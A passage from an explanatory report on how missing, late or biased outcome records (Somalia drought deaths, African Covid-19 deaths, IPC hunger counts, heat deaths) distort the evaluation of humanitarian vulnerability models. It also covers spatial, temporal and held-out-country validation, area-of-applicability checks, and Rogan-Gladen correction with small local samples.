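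Google reduced the problem of missing reports in three ways. It limited the model to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, where news coverage is denser. It also checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the score. But checking alerts can't reveal floods that had neither an alert nor a news report. Finally, it calculated recall from GDACS instead of Groundsource, which makes the test more independent. GDACS mostly covers high-impact floods, though, so the result may not apply to smaller ones.

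Zlydenko and Cohen left countries with fewer than ten recorded events off their maps because the scores would be too noisy. They add that many African countries have too little ground truth beyond Groundsource to estimate the model's accuracy. If the model issues few warnings in one of these countries, its users can't tell whether the country has few floods or reports few of them.

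## When outcomes are recorded late, wrongly or never

Records of hunger, disease and heat can be as incomplete as news reports of floods. Where countries don't register deaths, researchers estimate them later from surveys, burial registers and statistical models. A new estimate can therefore make the same vulnerability model look more or less accurate.

### Somalia's drought deaths

Somalia held its last census in 1975 and has no reliable system for registering deaths. During the 2011 famine, nobody knew how many people were dying. According to FEWS NET's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity* (2013), the service first warned of drought in August 2010 and issued 16 warnings with the UN's food security unit for Somalia as conditions got worse. The first estimate of the death toll came out in May 2013, more than a year after the famine ended.

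| | 2010–2012 famine | 2022–2024 drought |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of famine | March 2011, if the next rains failed | September 2022, for two districts |
| Famine declared | July 2011 | Never |
| First estimate of deaths | May 2013 | March 2023, for 2022 only |
| Later estimate | | October 2026 |

The 2013 study estimated 258,000 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the crisis). These peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, the period in which the UN declared the famine. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* reports that excess deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before relief agencies mobilised. The evidence that the warnings had been right came too late to persuade anybody who had doubted them.

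The first estimate for the later drought came much sooner. UNICEF announced it on 20 March 2023 in *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022* (2023). In October 2026, *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) revised the figure for 2022 to 36,200, with a range from 1,700 to 61,600. It also estimated 71,100 excess deaths (28,200 to 125,100) from January 2022 to June 2024.

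The range is wide because of how the team had to work:

1. They collected 496 surveys in which aid agencies had asked households who had died in about the last three months.
2. They estimated how many people lived in each district each month, using four conflicting population sources and records of displacement.
3. They fitted a formula that links deaths to a drought index, admissions for malnutrition, and suspected cases of measles and malaria. The formula fills in the districts and months that no survey covered.
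4. They subtracted the deaths expected at the rate seen in a period without drought.

The last step makes the result very sensitive to small errors:

excess deaths = (death rate − normal death rate) × people × days

Somalia had about 18.9 million people, so a difference of 0.01 deaths per 10,000 people a day amounts to about 6,900 deaths a year. *From insight to action* (2023) estimated that the drought raised the death rate only from 0.33 to 0.38. When Ouchtar's team took 2020–21 as the normal period instead of 2015–16, their total rose from 71,100 to 104,700.

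For the first half of 2024, Ouchtar and colleagues estimated 3,600 fewer deaths than normal among all ages but 10,100 more than normal among children under five. Together these figures imply an implausible 13,700 fewer deaths than normal among older children and adults. The two estimates come from separate models, and the team acknowledges that this may exaggerate the share of deaths among children, which they put at 91% for the whole period.

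The estimates are also hard to use as ground truth for a drought model. In places without surveys they depend partly on a drought index, so a model that uses similar data would agree with them to some extent even if both were wrong. They may also miss shocks unrelated to drought. Satellite images of cemeteries in Mogadishu suggest that burials rose by about 50% during the first wave of Covid-19, with 4,000 to 11,000 excess deaths, but neither the new series nor the surveys show a rise.

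Even with death estimates, it is hard to say whether the famine warning of September 2022 was a false alarm. The average death rate in Banadir, the region that contains Mogadishu, was 0.57 per 10,000 people a day over the drought, far below the famine threshold of 2. But that average hides the deaths in the city's settlements for displaced people, where the rate was 2.3 soon after people arrived. Other surveys found similar rates in settlements elsewhere. Aid may also have prevented a famine.

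A lack of death records can delay the classification itself. *Rethinking current famine classification* reports that about 95% of Gaza's population was in IPC phase 3 or higher from December 2023 to October 2025. Without robust mortality data, the IPC's review committee delayed its conclusion that the situation had reached famine, so until then a forecast of famine in Gaza would have been counted as wrong.

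### Covid-19 deaths in Africa

A record can also appear on time and be badly wrong. In April 2020 the UN Economic Commission for Africa projected between 300,000 and 3.3 million Covid-19 deaths on the continent, depending on how strictly governments limited contact. In May, WHO's Africa office projected 83,000 to 190,000 deaths in the first year if containment failed. African countries reported about 175,000 deaths over the whole pandemic. *COVID-19 mortality sentinel surveillance at a tertiary referral hospital in Lusaka, Zambia* describes that total as likely to be too low. Many people took the reported numbers at face value and tried to explain an "Africa paradox" by the climate, genetics or earlier exposure to other coronaviruses.

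Gill, Mwananyanda and colleagues (2022), in *What is the prevalence of COVID-19 detection by PCR among deceased individuals*, swabbed 1,118 bodies between January and June 2021 at a morgue that handles about 80% of deaths in Lusaka, Zambia's capital. They found the virus in 32%, after adjusting for having sampled fewer of the people who died outside health facilities. Doctors had identified only about a tenth of these infections before death. Nearly three quarters of all deaths occurred outside health facilities, and only 1.8% of those people had been tested, compared with more than half of those who died in a facility.

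A positive swab does not prove that the virus killed the person. Counting excess deaths avoids this problem, but Lusaka's burial register was unreliable. Registrations fell sharply in all age groups in March and April 2020, probably because the pandemic disrupted the registry and not because fewer people were dying. In *Using mortuary and burial data to place COVID-19 in Lusaka, Zambia*, Sheppard, Watson and colleagues (2023) used children's burials to estimate how much registration had changed, since Covid-19 rarely kills children.

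Suppose the register normally shows 100 child deaths and 200 adult deaths a week, and one week it shows 70 and 200. The recorded total has fallen from 300 to 270. But if the true number of child deaths has not changed, the office is recording only 70% of burials, and the true number of adult deaths is 200 ÷ 0.7, or about 286, which is 86 more than usual.

With a fuller version of this method, the team estimated 3,212 excess deaths in Lusaka in 2020 (range 2,104 to 4,591), an increase of 18.5%. Officials had confirmed 223 Covid-19 deaths in the whole province during the first wave. The estimate assumes that the pandemic did not change the number of children who died. If it did, for example by keeping them away from clinics, the correction would be wrong.

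Sheppard and colleagues then ran a transmission model using death rates by age taken mostly from rich countries. The results agreed with both the burial data and the swabs in this city, although those death rates had looked far too high for Africa. Zambia's population is so young that its expected death rate per infection was the second lowest in the world, which explains part of the low toll without assuming any special protection.

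It is harder to say whether the projections for the whole continent were right. WHO later estimated 320 excess deaths per million people in its African region in 2020. That is around 350,000 deaths in a population of about 1.1 billion, nearly twice the top of WHO's own projection for the first year. Some of those deaths had other causes, such as disrupted health care. But 41 of the region's 47 countries had no data that WHO could use, so for most of them the estimate relies on patterns from countries with better records. For Zambia, the uncertainty range ran from 230 fewer deaths per million than normal to 820 more. The projection looks too high against the reported deaths and too low against the excess deaths, and neither record is good enough to show whether it was right.

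### The preparedness index that seemed to fail

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. Within months, researchers noticed that countries with high scores were reporting more Covid-19 deaths per person than countries with low scores. Three correlations show how this result depends on the measure of deaths. The first comes from *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which compared 183 countries, provides the other two.

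| Measure of deaths | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million, early 2020 | +0.31 |
| Estimated excess deaths per person, 2020–21 | +0.11 |
| Estimated excess deaths, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

If a preparedness index works, countries with higher scores should have lower death rates. But countries that fail to record many of their deaths appear to have lower death rates than they do. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and a poorly prepared one loses 3,000. If the first records 75% of its deaths and the second 9%, they report 750 and 270 deaths per million.

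Age matters because Covid-19 mostly kills old people, and the countries with high scores tend to have older populations. The 2023 study divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at the death rates of the United States:

adjusted ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over ages (US death rate at that age × people of that age)

Suppose the US rates are 0.1% below age 65 and 1.5% above it. A country of a million people, 20% of them over 65, would have 800 + 3,000 = 3,800 expected deaths. A country of the same size with 3% over 65 would have 970 + 450 = 1,420. If each has 2,000 excess deaths, the ratio of excess to expected deaths is 0.53 in the older country and 1.41 in the younger one, so the older country did much better than its crude death rate suggests.

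Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparedness does reduce deaths, but their evidence is weaker than the correlation of −0.39 suggests. Their excess deaths come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that models deaths for countries without good records. They could not reproduce the result with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that those two sources rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back some of the original bias. That objection is reasonable, but their conclusion still depends on one group's estimates of uncounted deaths. If that group uses data about countries' health systems to fill gaps in the records, its method could also create some of the correlation with an index of health systems.

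Some of the 2023 team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that helps produce the index, so they had an interest in its success. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, by a separate team in Belgrade, supports part of their case. It attributes much of the original result to misclassified deaths, older populations and the early arrival of the virus in rich countries.

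The parts of the index most strongly correlated with fewer deaths were government effectiveness (−0.60) and the general risk environment (−0.59), which includes political stability and infrastructure. Real-time disease surveillance, which is more specific to epidemics, had a correlation of −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. A simpler measure of how well a country is governed might have done as well as the whole index.

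The date of the test matters too. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. An evaluator would have rejected the index in mid-2020 and endorsed it a year later. By then, however, vaccines had arrived, and the first countries to get them were mostly rich ones with high scores.

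### Hunger counts just below the threshold

Errors in the IPC phases distort both the food-crisis models and their scores. In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Lentz, Baylis and colleagues (2025) found evidence in nearly 10,000 assessments made between 2017 and 2023 that analysts underestimate hunger. Many people who use the classifications suspect analysts of exaggerating hunger to attract money, a suspicion the team heard in more than 20 interviews.

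Their first test looked at the 20% line between phases 2 and 3. If analysts reported what they saw, the number of areas should change smoothly across the line. The team grouped the areas by the share of people in crisis, rounded to the nearest 5%, and drew a smooth curve through the counts. The 15% group had 46% more areas than the curve predicted, while the 25% and 30% groups had 15% and 19% fewer. Analysts seem to have pushed some doubtful areas below the line.

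The second test covered 1,849 assessments for which the team had the same survey results as the analysts. These surveys measure hunger in different ways, such as by what a family has eaten or whether it has skipped meals, and the measures often disagree. The average of the measures implied 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, but the analysts had counted 226.9 million, more than a fifth fewer. Only about 6.5% of this gap of 66.2 million people came from areas near the threshold.

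The average can be wrong, however. Analysts are supposed to use their judgement, and they may know that a measure misleads in a particular place. Eating wild foods, for example, is a sign of desperation in some areas but an ordinary habit in others. Analysts may also have allowed for expected food aid. The team could test this only in Afghanistan, where aid seemed to explain at most a little of the gap. Leaving out any one measure made no real difference to the result, which makes it less likely that the analysts were rightly ignoring a single bad one.

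Lentz and colleagues found the largest undercounts where the measures disagreed most. Kathy Baylis, a member of the team, said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the analysts probably undercount when in doubt because they worry about being accused of exaggerating. If so, the critics' suspicion of exaggeration contributed to the undercounts.

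This caution can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose 22% of a district's people are in crisis and the analysts, unsure, record 18%. A prediction of phase 3 is then scored as a false alarm, and a prediction of phase 2 is scored as correct. A model trained on such records will also learn to keep its predictions below the phase 3 threshold. The effect differs between countries (the bunching is clear in Lebanon and Madagascar), so a model could lose accuracy when it is moved to another country because of this difference in measurement alone.

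### Heat deaths that nobody records

Sub-Saharan Africa has almost no records of heatwave impacts to correct. *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves* (Harrington and Otto, 2020) reports that the disaster database EM-DAT listed only two heatwaves in the region since 1900, with 71 deaths in total. For Europe, it listed 83 heatwaves in about forty years, with more than 140,000 deaths. Africa's climate can't explain the difference, since extreme heat is common there and increasing.

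Heat rarely appears on a death certificate. It kills mostly through heart attacks, strokes and other illnesses that also kill people in cool weather, so researchers have to find its victims by counting. They compare deaths on hot days with deaths on normal days and calculate a relative risk, r, for each temperature:

extra deaths on a hot day = normal daily deaths × (r − 1)

In a city with 100 deaths on a normal day, five days with r = 1.3 cause 150 extra deaths. To estimate r, a researcher needs the date of nearly every death over many years. Few places in sub-Saharan Africa have these records.

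The household surveys that Ouchtar's team used in Somalia wouldn't help detect heatwave deaths, because a heatwave is too short. Suppose a survey covers 600 households averaging 5.3 people and asks about the past 93 days. At 0.33 deaths per 10,000 people a day, interviewers should hear of about ten deaths. A five-day heatwave that raised the death rate by 30% would add only 0.16 deaths, which no survey of this size could detect. Drought raises the death rate for months, so its effect can show up in these surveys.

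An analyst could still apply a European heat curve to Niamey or Kano. It might overstate the danger, because people there are used to high temperatures and are much younger on average, or understate it, because few have air conditioning and many work outdoors. Checking the curve against EM-DAT would be worse than not checking it, because the database records almost no heat deaths in the region. A model that predicted none would match it almost perfectly, while a model that correctly predicted thousands would seem absurd. Any system trained on the database will likewise predict that African heat is nearly harmless.

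Analysts can partly solve this by using data from the few places that record dates of death. In some African districts, researchers visit every household several times a year and record each death. City burial registers like Lusaka's could also help, if analysts can distinguish the effect of heat on the burial count from the effect of registry closures. Both sources cover small and unusual parts of the continent, so a heat model tested there would still have to transfer to the rest of it.

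### The loss of records in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best records have recently stopped or shrunk. On 27 January 2025 the US government ordered the contractor that manages FEWS NET to stop work, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. FEWS NET (2025) announced its return in June, with monthly reports on selected countries starting in July. The interruption affected the assessments due in February and June. The World Bank therefore had only one of the year's three regular rounds for its first estimate of hunger in 2025, according to its *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026).

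The restored service can't fully replace the missing rounds, because nobody can go back and ask families what they ate in those months. Forecasters also lose the outcome for every projection that covered that period.

FEWS NET then paused reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen in August 2026. Rockefeller Foundation president Rajiv Shah said 38.1 million people in the three countries were expected to face crisis levels of hunger that year (Shah, in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*). Even if reporting resumed in September as promised, the summer's record would have a gap. According to NPR, FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since autumn 2025.

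Household surveys have declined as well, and both FEWS NET and the IPC depend on them. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) carried out 1.1 million interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026), a Center for Global Development paper co-written by a WFP director, adds that many offices now survey households once a year instead of twice and that some areas thought to be less vulnerable are not surveyed. In Sudan, where there was famine, agencies completed fewer than half of the malnutrition surveys planned for 2025. In the March 2026 round of assessments in West and Central Africa, only two of the 18 countries had new primary data to use.

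These cuts are not random, and dropping the areas thought to be safe removes the evidence that could show that judgement was wrong. The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, which compiles the IPC's results, had no usable data for 18 of the 65 countries it selected. The World Bank estimates that about 44 million people in those 18 countries were living in crisis conditions in 2025.

WFP hopes that models can fill some of the gaps. It and Google Research have built one that forecasts households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a forecast of no change would score, since such forecasts are often accurate over so short a period. The model also needs interviews for training and testing. IFPRI's *When crises disappear from view* (October 2026) warns that AI and remote sensing can't replace regular data from households, and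 names Somalia and Nigeria among the countries where coverage has shrunk.

Funding cuts in Somalia could distort the next estimate of deaths. The formula in the October 2026 study treats admissions for malnutrition as a sign of rising mortality. NPR reports that 205 clinics that fed malnourished children there have closed for lack of money. Children who would have gone to them will no longer appear in the admissions data. If the researchers apply the same formula to 2026 without correcting for the closures, they could estimate fewer deaths simply because fewer clinics were open.

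## Tests that predict whether a model will transfer

An analyst who has no outcome records from the target country can only test a borrowed model on other countries' records, after leaving some of them out of training. The score depends heavily on which records the analyst leaves out.

### Four ways to split the records

Suppose a table covers ten countries, with 20 districts in each and ten years of data, or 2,000 rows in all.

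1. Random split. The analyst shuffles the rows, fits the model to 1,800 of them and scores it on the other 200. Nearly every test district also appears in the training data, in other years.
2. Split by time. The analyst fits the model to the first eight years and scores it on the last two.
3. Split by region. The analyst groups neighbouring districts into blocks, withholds all ten years of one block, and repeats this until every block has been the test set.
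4. Held-out country. The analyst withholds all 200 rows from one country, fits the model to the other nine countries, and repeats this for each country.

In a strict test, the hidden records also play no part in earlier steps, such as choosing the inputs. This is easy to get wrong. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) mapped poverty in Sri Lanka, using a neural network to turn satellite images into inputs for their main model. They acknowledge they cannot confirm whether the network's training excluded the districts they withheld for testing.

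### How neighbours inflate a score

An invented country has four valleys with two districts each. A model whose only input is altitude predicts that a new district has the same share of people short of food as the training district closest in altitude.

| Valley | Altitude of the two districts (m) | People short of food | Average error, one district withheld (points) | Average error, whole valley withheld (points) |
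|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300, 310 | 10%, 12% | 2 | 29 |
| East | 600, 610 | 40%, 38% | 2 | 25.5 |
| South | 900, 910 | 15%, 17% | 2 | 28 |
| West | 1,200, 1,210 | 50%, 48% | 2 | 32 |

Altitude has nothing to do with hunger in this country, but it identifies which valley a district is in. A model that predicts hunger from altitude therefore looks excellent when the analyst withholds one district at a time, because the district's neighbour stays in the training data. When the analyst withholds a whole valley at a time, the model's average error is 28.6 points, compared with 20.3 for ignoring altitude and predicting the average of the other three valleys.

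A random test split overstated how well a model of central African forests would predict in new places. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used measurements of 11.8 million trees in five countries to estimate the weight of the forest in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then trained a random forest to predict those weights from satellite, climate and terrain data. On squares withheld at random, the model explained 53% of the variation, with a typical error of 19%. When they withheld whole clusters of squares up to 150 km across, it explained 14% and the error rose to 26%, barely better than the 27.7% from predicting the average everywhere. For squares more than 100 km from any training data, the model explained almost nothing.

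A random forest with only the map coordinates as inputs did about as well as the full model. Ploton's team also found that the satellite and environmental data were enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, so the model was probably using them the way the invented model uses altitude. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites similar drops for two other global maps, from 46% to 19% of the variation explained for soil worms and from 62% to 30% for a leaf trait.

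### Satellite poverty maps in withheld countries

Poverty maps are closer to vulnerability models, and researchers have tested them on countries left out of training. A neural network learns from places where interviewers have asked households what they own, then estimates wealth from satellite images of other places. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests of how well models perform under new conditions, includes a task called PovertyMap. It uses images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries, adapted from a dataset built for *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In each of five rounds, the developers trained the network on 13 or 14 countries, chose its settings using four or five others, and scored it on the remaining four or five.

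The table gives the correlation between estimated and surveyed wealth. For the last row, the developers trained a network on the same amount of data drawn from all 23 countries.

| | All places | Rural places | Urban places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in the training data | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Withheld countries | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Same countries as in the row above, but no longer withheld | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

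The last row rules out that the withheld countries were simply harder to map. The overall correlation fell by only 0.04, but much of it comes from distinguishing towns, which are usually richer, from countryside. Among rural places, the share of variation that the network explains (the square of the correlation) fell from about 32% to 21%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports nearly the same overall drop in a new run of the task, from 0.87 to 0.83 in ten withheld countries.

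Models trained on data from other countries are sometimes more accurate than models trained on local data. In *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020), models trained on 24 countries and tested on a 25th were usually less accurate than models trained within the country, but they were more accurate in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Togo.

All of these scores may make the maps look more accurate than they are. Correlation ignores errors in the overall level, as it did with Google's flu estimates. If a network rated every village in a new country 20 points too rich on a 100-point scale, the correlation would not change, but an agency that sent money to villages below 30 points would miss most of those it meant to reach. Errors for individual places can also be large even when the score is high. The network in *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues,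 2026) explains 75% of the variation in wealth across about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. With a poverty line of 20 points out of 100, it still placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line.

Finally, withholding a country's survey to test a model is only possible where a survey exists. Countries without one may be unusual, for example because a war has kept interviewers out. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) describes a map that covers 135 countries and was built with survey data from 56, so at least 79 of the countries it covers contributed no survey data.

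### Countries as the sample size

PovertyMap covers 19,669 places but only 23 countries, so the sample size for a claim about a new country is 23, because villages in one country share a government, an economy and ways of building. A thousand more villages in Kenya would improve the estimates for Kenya but reveal little about how much Kenya differs from Chad. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) similarly argue in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that field data from only a few clusters contain little independent information about how conditions vary over longer distances.

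Suppose an analyst withholds each of 20 countries in turn and the model passes every test. If the model would fail in 14% of countries, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86²⁰). Even a perfect record therefore rules out only failure rates above about one country in seven, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in 20 with the same confidence would take 59 countries without a failure, however many villages each one has. These figures are optimistic because they treat the countries as a random sample and the tests as independent.

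An average score across withheld places can hide failures in some of them. Algama's team scored their map of Sri Lanka by how many of the poorest quarter of 13,985 communities it identified. It identified 87% when the team withheld communities at random and 83% when they withheld whole administrative divisions. The team then withheld each of the nine provinces in turn and ranked the communities within it. The map identified 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province, which was badly affected by the civil war. Choosing communities at random would have identified 25%. A test on Western Province alone would have suggested that the model transfers almost perfectly.

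### The objection to spatial splits

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues argue that withholding large blocks can make a good map look bad. They treated an existing forest map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. Then they drew 500 sample squares, fitted a random forest and estimated its error with each kind of split. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

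When the samples were spread evenly or at random, the random split gave nearly the right error, while the spatial splits overstated it. A spatial split scores the model only on squares far from any training data, but when samples cover the whole map, most squares have one nearby. When the samples were clustered, the random split understated the error, and the spatial splits still overstated it.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring the outcome at randomly chosen points across the mapped area. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some points are close to the training data. For a borrowed model, this would mean collecting outcomes in the target country.

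Their experiment concerns maps of an area that already has samples, but a target country without records has none. Linnenbrink and colleagues reran it and added the case of a model fitted in one region and applied to another. In that case, every split underestimated the error, including the spatial ones. The new region contained conditions that the training data lacked, so withholding part of the training data could not reproduce them. Even a held-out-country score therefore probably overstates how well a model will perform in a new country.

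### Matching the split to the use

Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest making the test about as hard as the real task. If most places on the map will be 5 km from the nearest training point, the test places should be too. If they will be 500 km away, the analyst should leave out of training any point within 500 km of a test place.

| Planned use | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Fill gaps between surveyed villages in one country | Random split, if the surveyed villages are a random sample |
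| Forecast next season in districts with past records | Split by time |
| Map a province that nobody has surveyed | Split by region |
| Estimate harm in a country without records | Held-out country |
| Forecast next season in a country without records | Held-out country, with the later years withheld as well |

Neighbouring countries can inflate a score just as neighbouring districts do, which is why Google's flood forecasters also tried withholding whole continents.

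The last row of the table combines two splits because a change of place and a change of date can reduce a model's performance more together than either does alone. In another *WILDS* task, a network identifies how people use a piece of land from a satellite image. The developers trained it on images taken before 2013 in every region of the world. On new locations photographed in the same years, it was right 69% of the time in Africa, one of its two best results. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right 32% of the time in Africa and 55% to 59% of the time elsewhere. A test that withheld only locations would not have shown this drop.

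### Flagging places unlike the training data

Held-out-country scores describe how a model does in new countries in general. An analyst also needs to know whether a particular target is too unusual for those scores to apply. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose a method that marks out a model's area of applicability, meaning the places where its test error should hold on average. It needs only the inputs from the target:

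1. Put all inputs on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that differences in irrelevant inputs count for little.
3. Measure the distance from the new place to the most similar training place, and divide it by the average distance between training places. The result is the dissimilarity index.
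4. Calculate the same index for each training place, using only training places outside its own test group. The value that 95% of them fall below is the threshold.

Suppose rainfall has an importance of 2 and food prices 1. A new district differs from its closest match in the training data by 0.6 standard deviations in rainfall and 0.5 in prices. The distance is √((2 × 0.6)² + (1 × 0.5)²), or 1.3. If the average distance between training places is 2.6, the index is 1.3 / 2.6, or 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, the district lies outside the area of applicability, and the analyst should not rely on the test score there.

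Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold after trying several values in 972 simulations on a map of Europe. In one simulation, they fitted a random forest to 50 points and estimated its error at 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. Disagreement among the trees, the random forest's own measure of uncertainty, did not follow the true errors, because the trees can agree about a place unlike anything in the training data.

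These simulations used the same formula to calculate the outcome from climate everywhere in Europe, so the method could not fail because of a relationship shift, which it can't detect. *WILDS* gives an example involving roofs. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used thatched roofs as a sign of poverty and metal roofs as a sign of wealth, but in another country metal roofs might belong to the poorer households. If a village there looked just like a Kenyan one from above, its dissimilarity index would be close to zero. The method would classify the model as applicable, but the model would rank the households in the wrong order.

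A model that a test flags may still happen to be right about an unfamiliar place, but nobody can tell without outcome data.

### Baselines, blind trials and local experts

Some errors get past every split of the records, and three simple checks can catch different ones.

Comparing a model with a persistence baseline, which repeats a past assessment, reveals when the model has learned only which places are usually hungry, as in the food-crisis studies. Such a model can do well when tested on a later period, and local experts may approve its map because it matches what they already know. But the baseline can't be used in a country that has never had an assessment.

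In a blind trial, such as the one at Lodi, modellers submit their predictions before they see any outcomes, so they can't tune the model to fit. A model tuned to known outcomes will easily beat a baseline on them, and a reviewer may find each of its settings reasonable. However, a blind trial tests a model only under the conditions that occur during the trial. If a drought model assumes the wrong variety of maize but the trial season is wet, it will correctly predict little harm and pass.

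Local experts can discover that the maize setting is wrong before any drought by asking what farmers plant. This is the only one of these checks that requires no recorded outcomes. It depends on choosing the right people, though, since Malawi's officials missed the outdated setting. Experts are also poor judges of the size of an error. An agronomist may know that farmers have switched varieties without knowing how much this will change the national estimate.

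### Peer review of humanitarian models

The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, has tried to make outside checks routine. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data published the *Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* in 2019 and updated it in March 2020, as Covid-19 projections were reaching aid agencies. According to the centre's *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice*, the sector had no common standard for documenting a model and its intended use, and no shared way to judge whether a model was sound and ready for operations. Technical specialists also often led the work and could overlook ethical problems. In its *Call for Reviewers*, the centre therefore seeks independent experts both in statistics or data science and in humanitarian ethics.

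The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* introduces the model card and evaluation matrix from an early review of Foresight, which forecasts forced displacement. The ethical review and final report were planned for when the model was ready for use.

Later reviews cover triggers that release aid money before a drought. *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (UN OCHA, 2022) describes one that releases funds if a seasonal forecast shows that below-average rain is likely enough over a large enough area. *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023) describes a similar scheme, which can release money from a UN emergency fund up to six months before the rainy season.

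Reviewers can check a rainfall trigger against past forecasts and past rain, which tests the hazard but not how many people a dry season would leave hungry. The reviews are not fully independent of the Centre, whose own analysts built the model behind the Burkina Faso trigger. According to Poirier in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, the framework offers advice and standards, so a poor review does not by itself stop an agency from using a model.

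## Correcting a model with a small number of local outcomes

Analysts need outcomes measured in a country to learn how well a borrowed model works there, and a few hundred may be enough. They can use these outcomes to change the model, as African Risk Capacity did after learning from interviews in Malawi that its maize setting was wrong. The flu model ARGO is updated this way every week. Analysts can also leave the model as it is and use the outcomes to correct its totals.

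### Correcting a rate for known errors

Suppose a model labels every household in a country as short of food or not. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of the households short of food that it labels correctly. Specificity is the share of the other households that it labels correctly. The rate the model reports includes some false labels and leaves out some true cases:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

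Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model labels 30% of households as short of food and its specificity is 0.9. If its sensitivity is 0.8, as in the source country, the true rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 29%. If its sensitivity in the target country is only 0.5, the true rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. In that case, an analyst who used the source country's sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the model's 30% was about right.

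Some wrong values can be detected because they produce impossible results. With a sensitivity of 0.25, the formula gives 133%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The source country's sensitivity of 0.8 gives a plausible result, so this check would miss an error in it.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East African border areas. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study compared a rapid test widely used in the region with laboratory results and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

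That specificity comes from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate would be 5.7% if none had tested positive and below zero if two had. When an outcome is rare, most people tested don't have it, so a small error in the estimated specificity can change the estimated number of false positives by as much as the number of true cases.

### How many records are enough

For a rate measured in a random sample of n records, the usual 95% margin of error is

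margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

When the outcome rate is 30%, 100 records give a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, 400 give ±4.5 and 1,600 give ±2.2. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. The size of the country hardly matters, so 400 records are nearly as informative about Nigeria as about Lesotho.

The formula assumes that the analyst draws each record independently. Interviewers usually save on travel by visiting many households in one village, and neighbours tend to be alike. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.1, 400 interviews spread evenly over 20 villages give only as much precision as about 140 independent ones, and the margin rises from 4.5 points to 7.6.

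Sensitivity is harder to measure because it is calculated only from the harmed households. If 5% of households are short of food, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of them, and a sensitivity estimate of 0.5 has a margin of error of 22 percentage points. A survey in a mild year therefore gives little evidence of whether the model would detect harm in a bad year.

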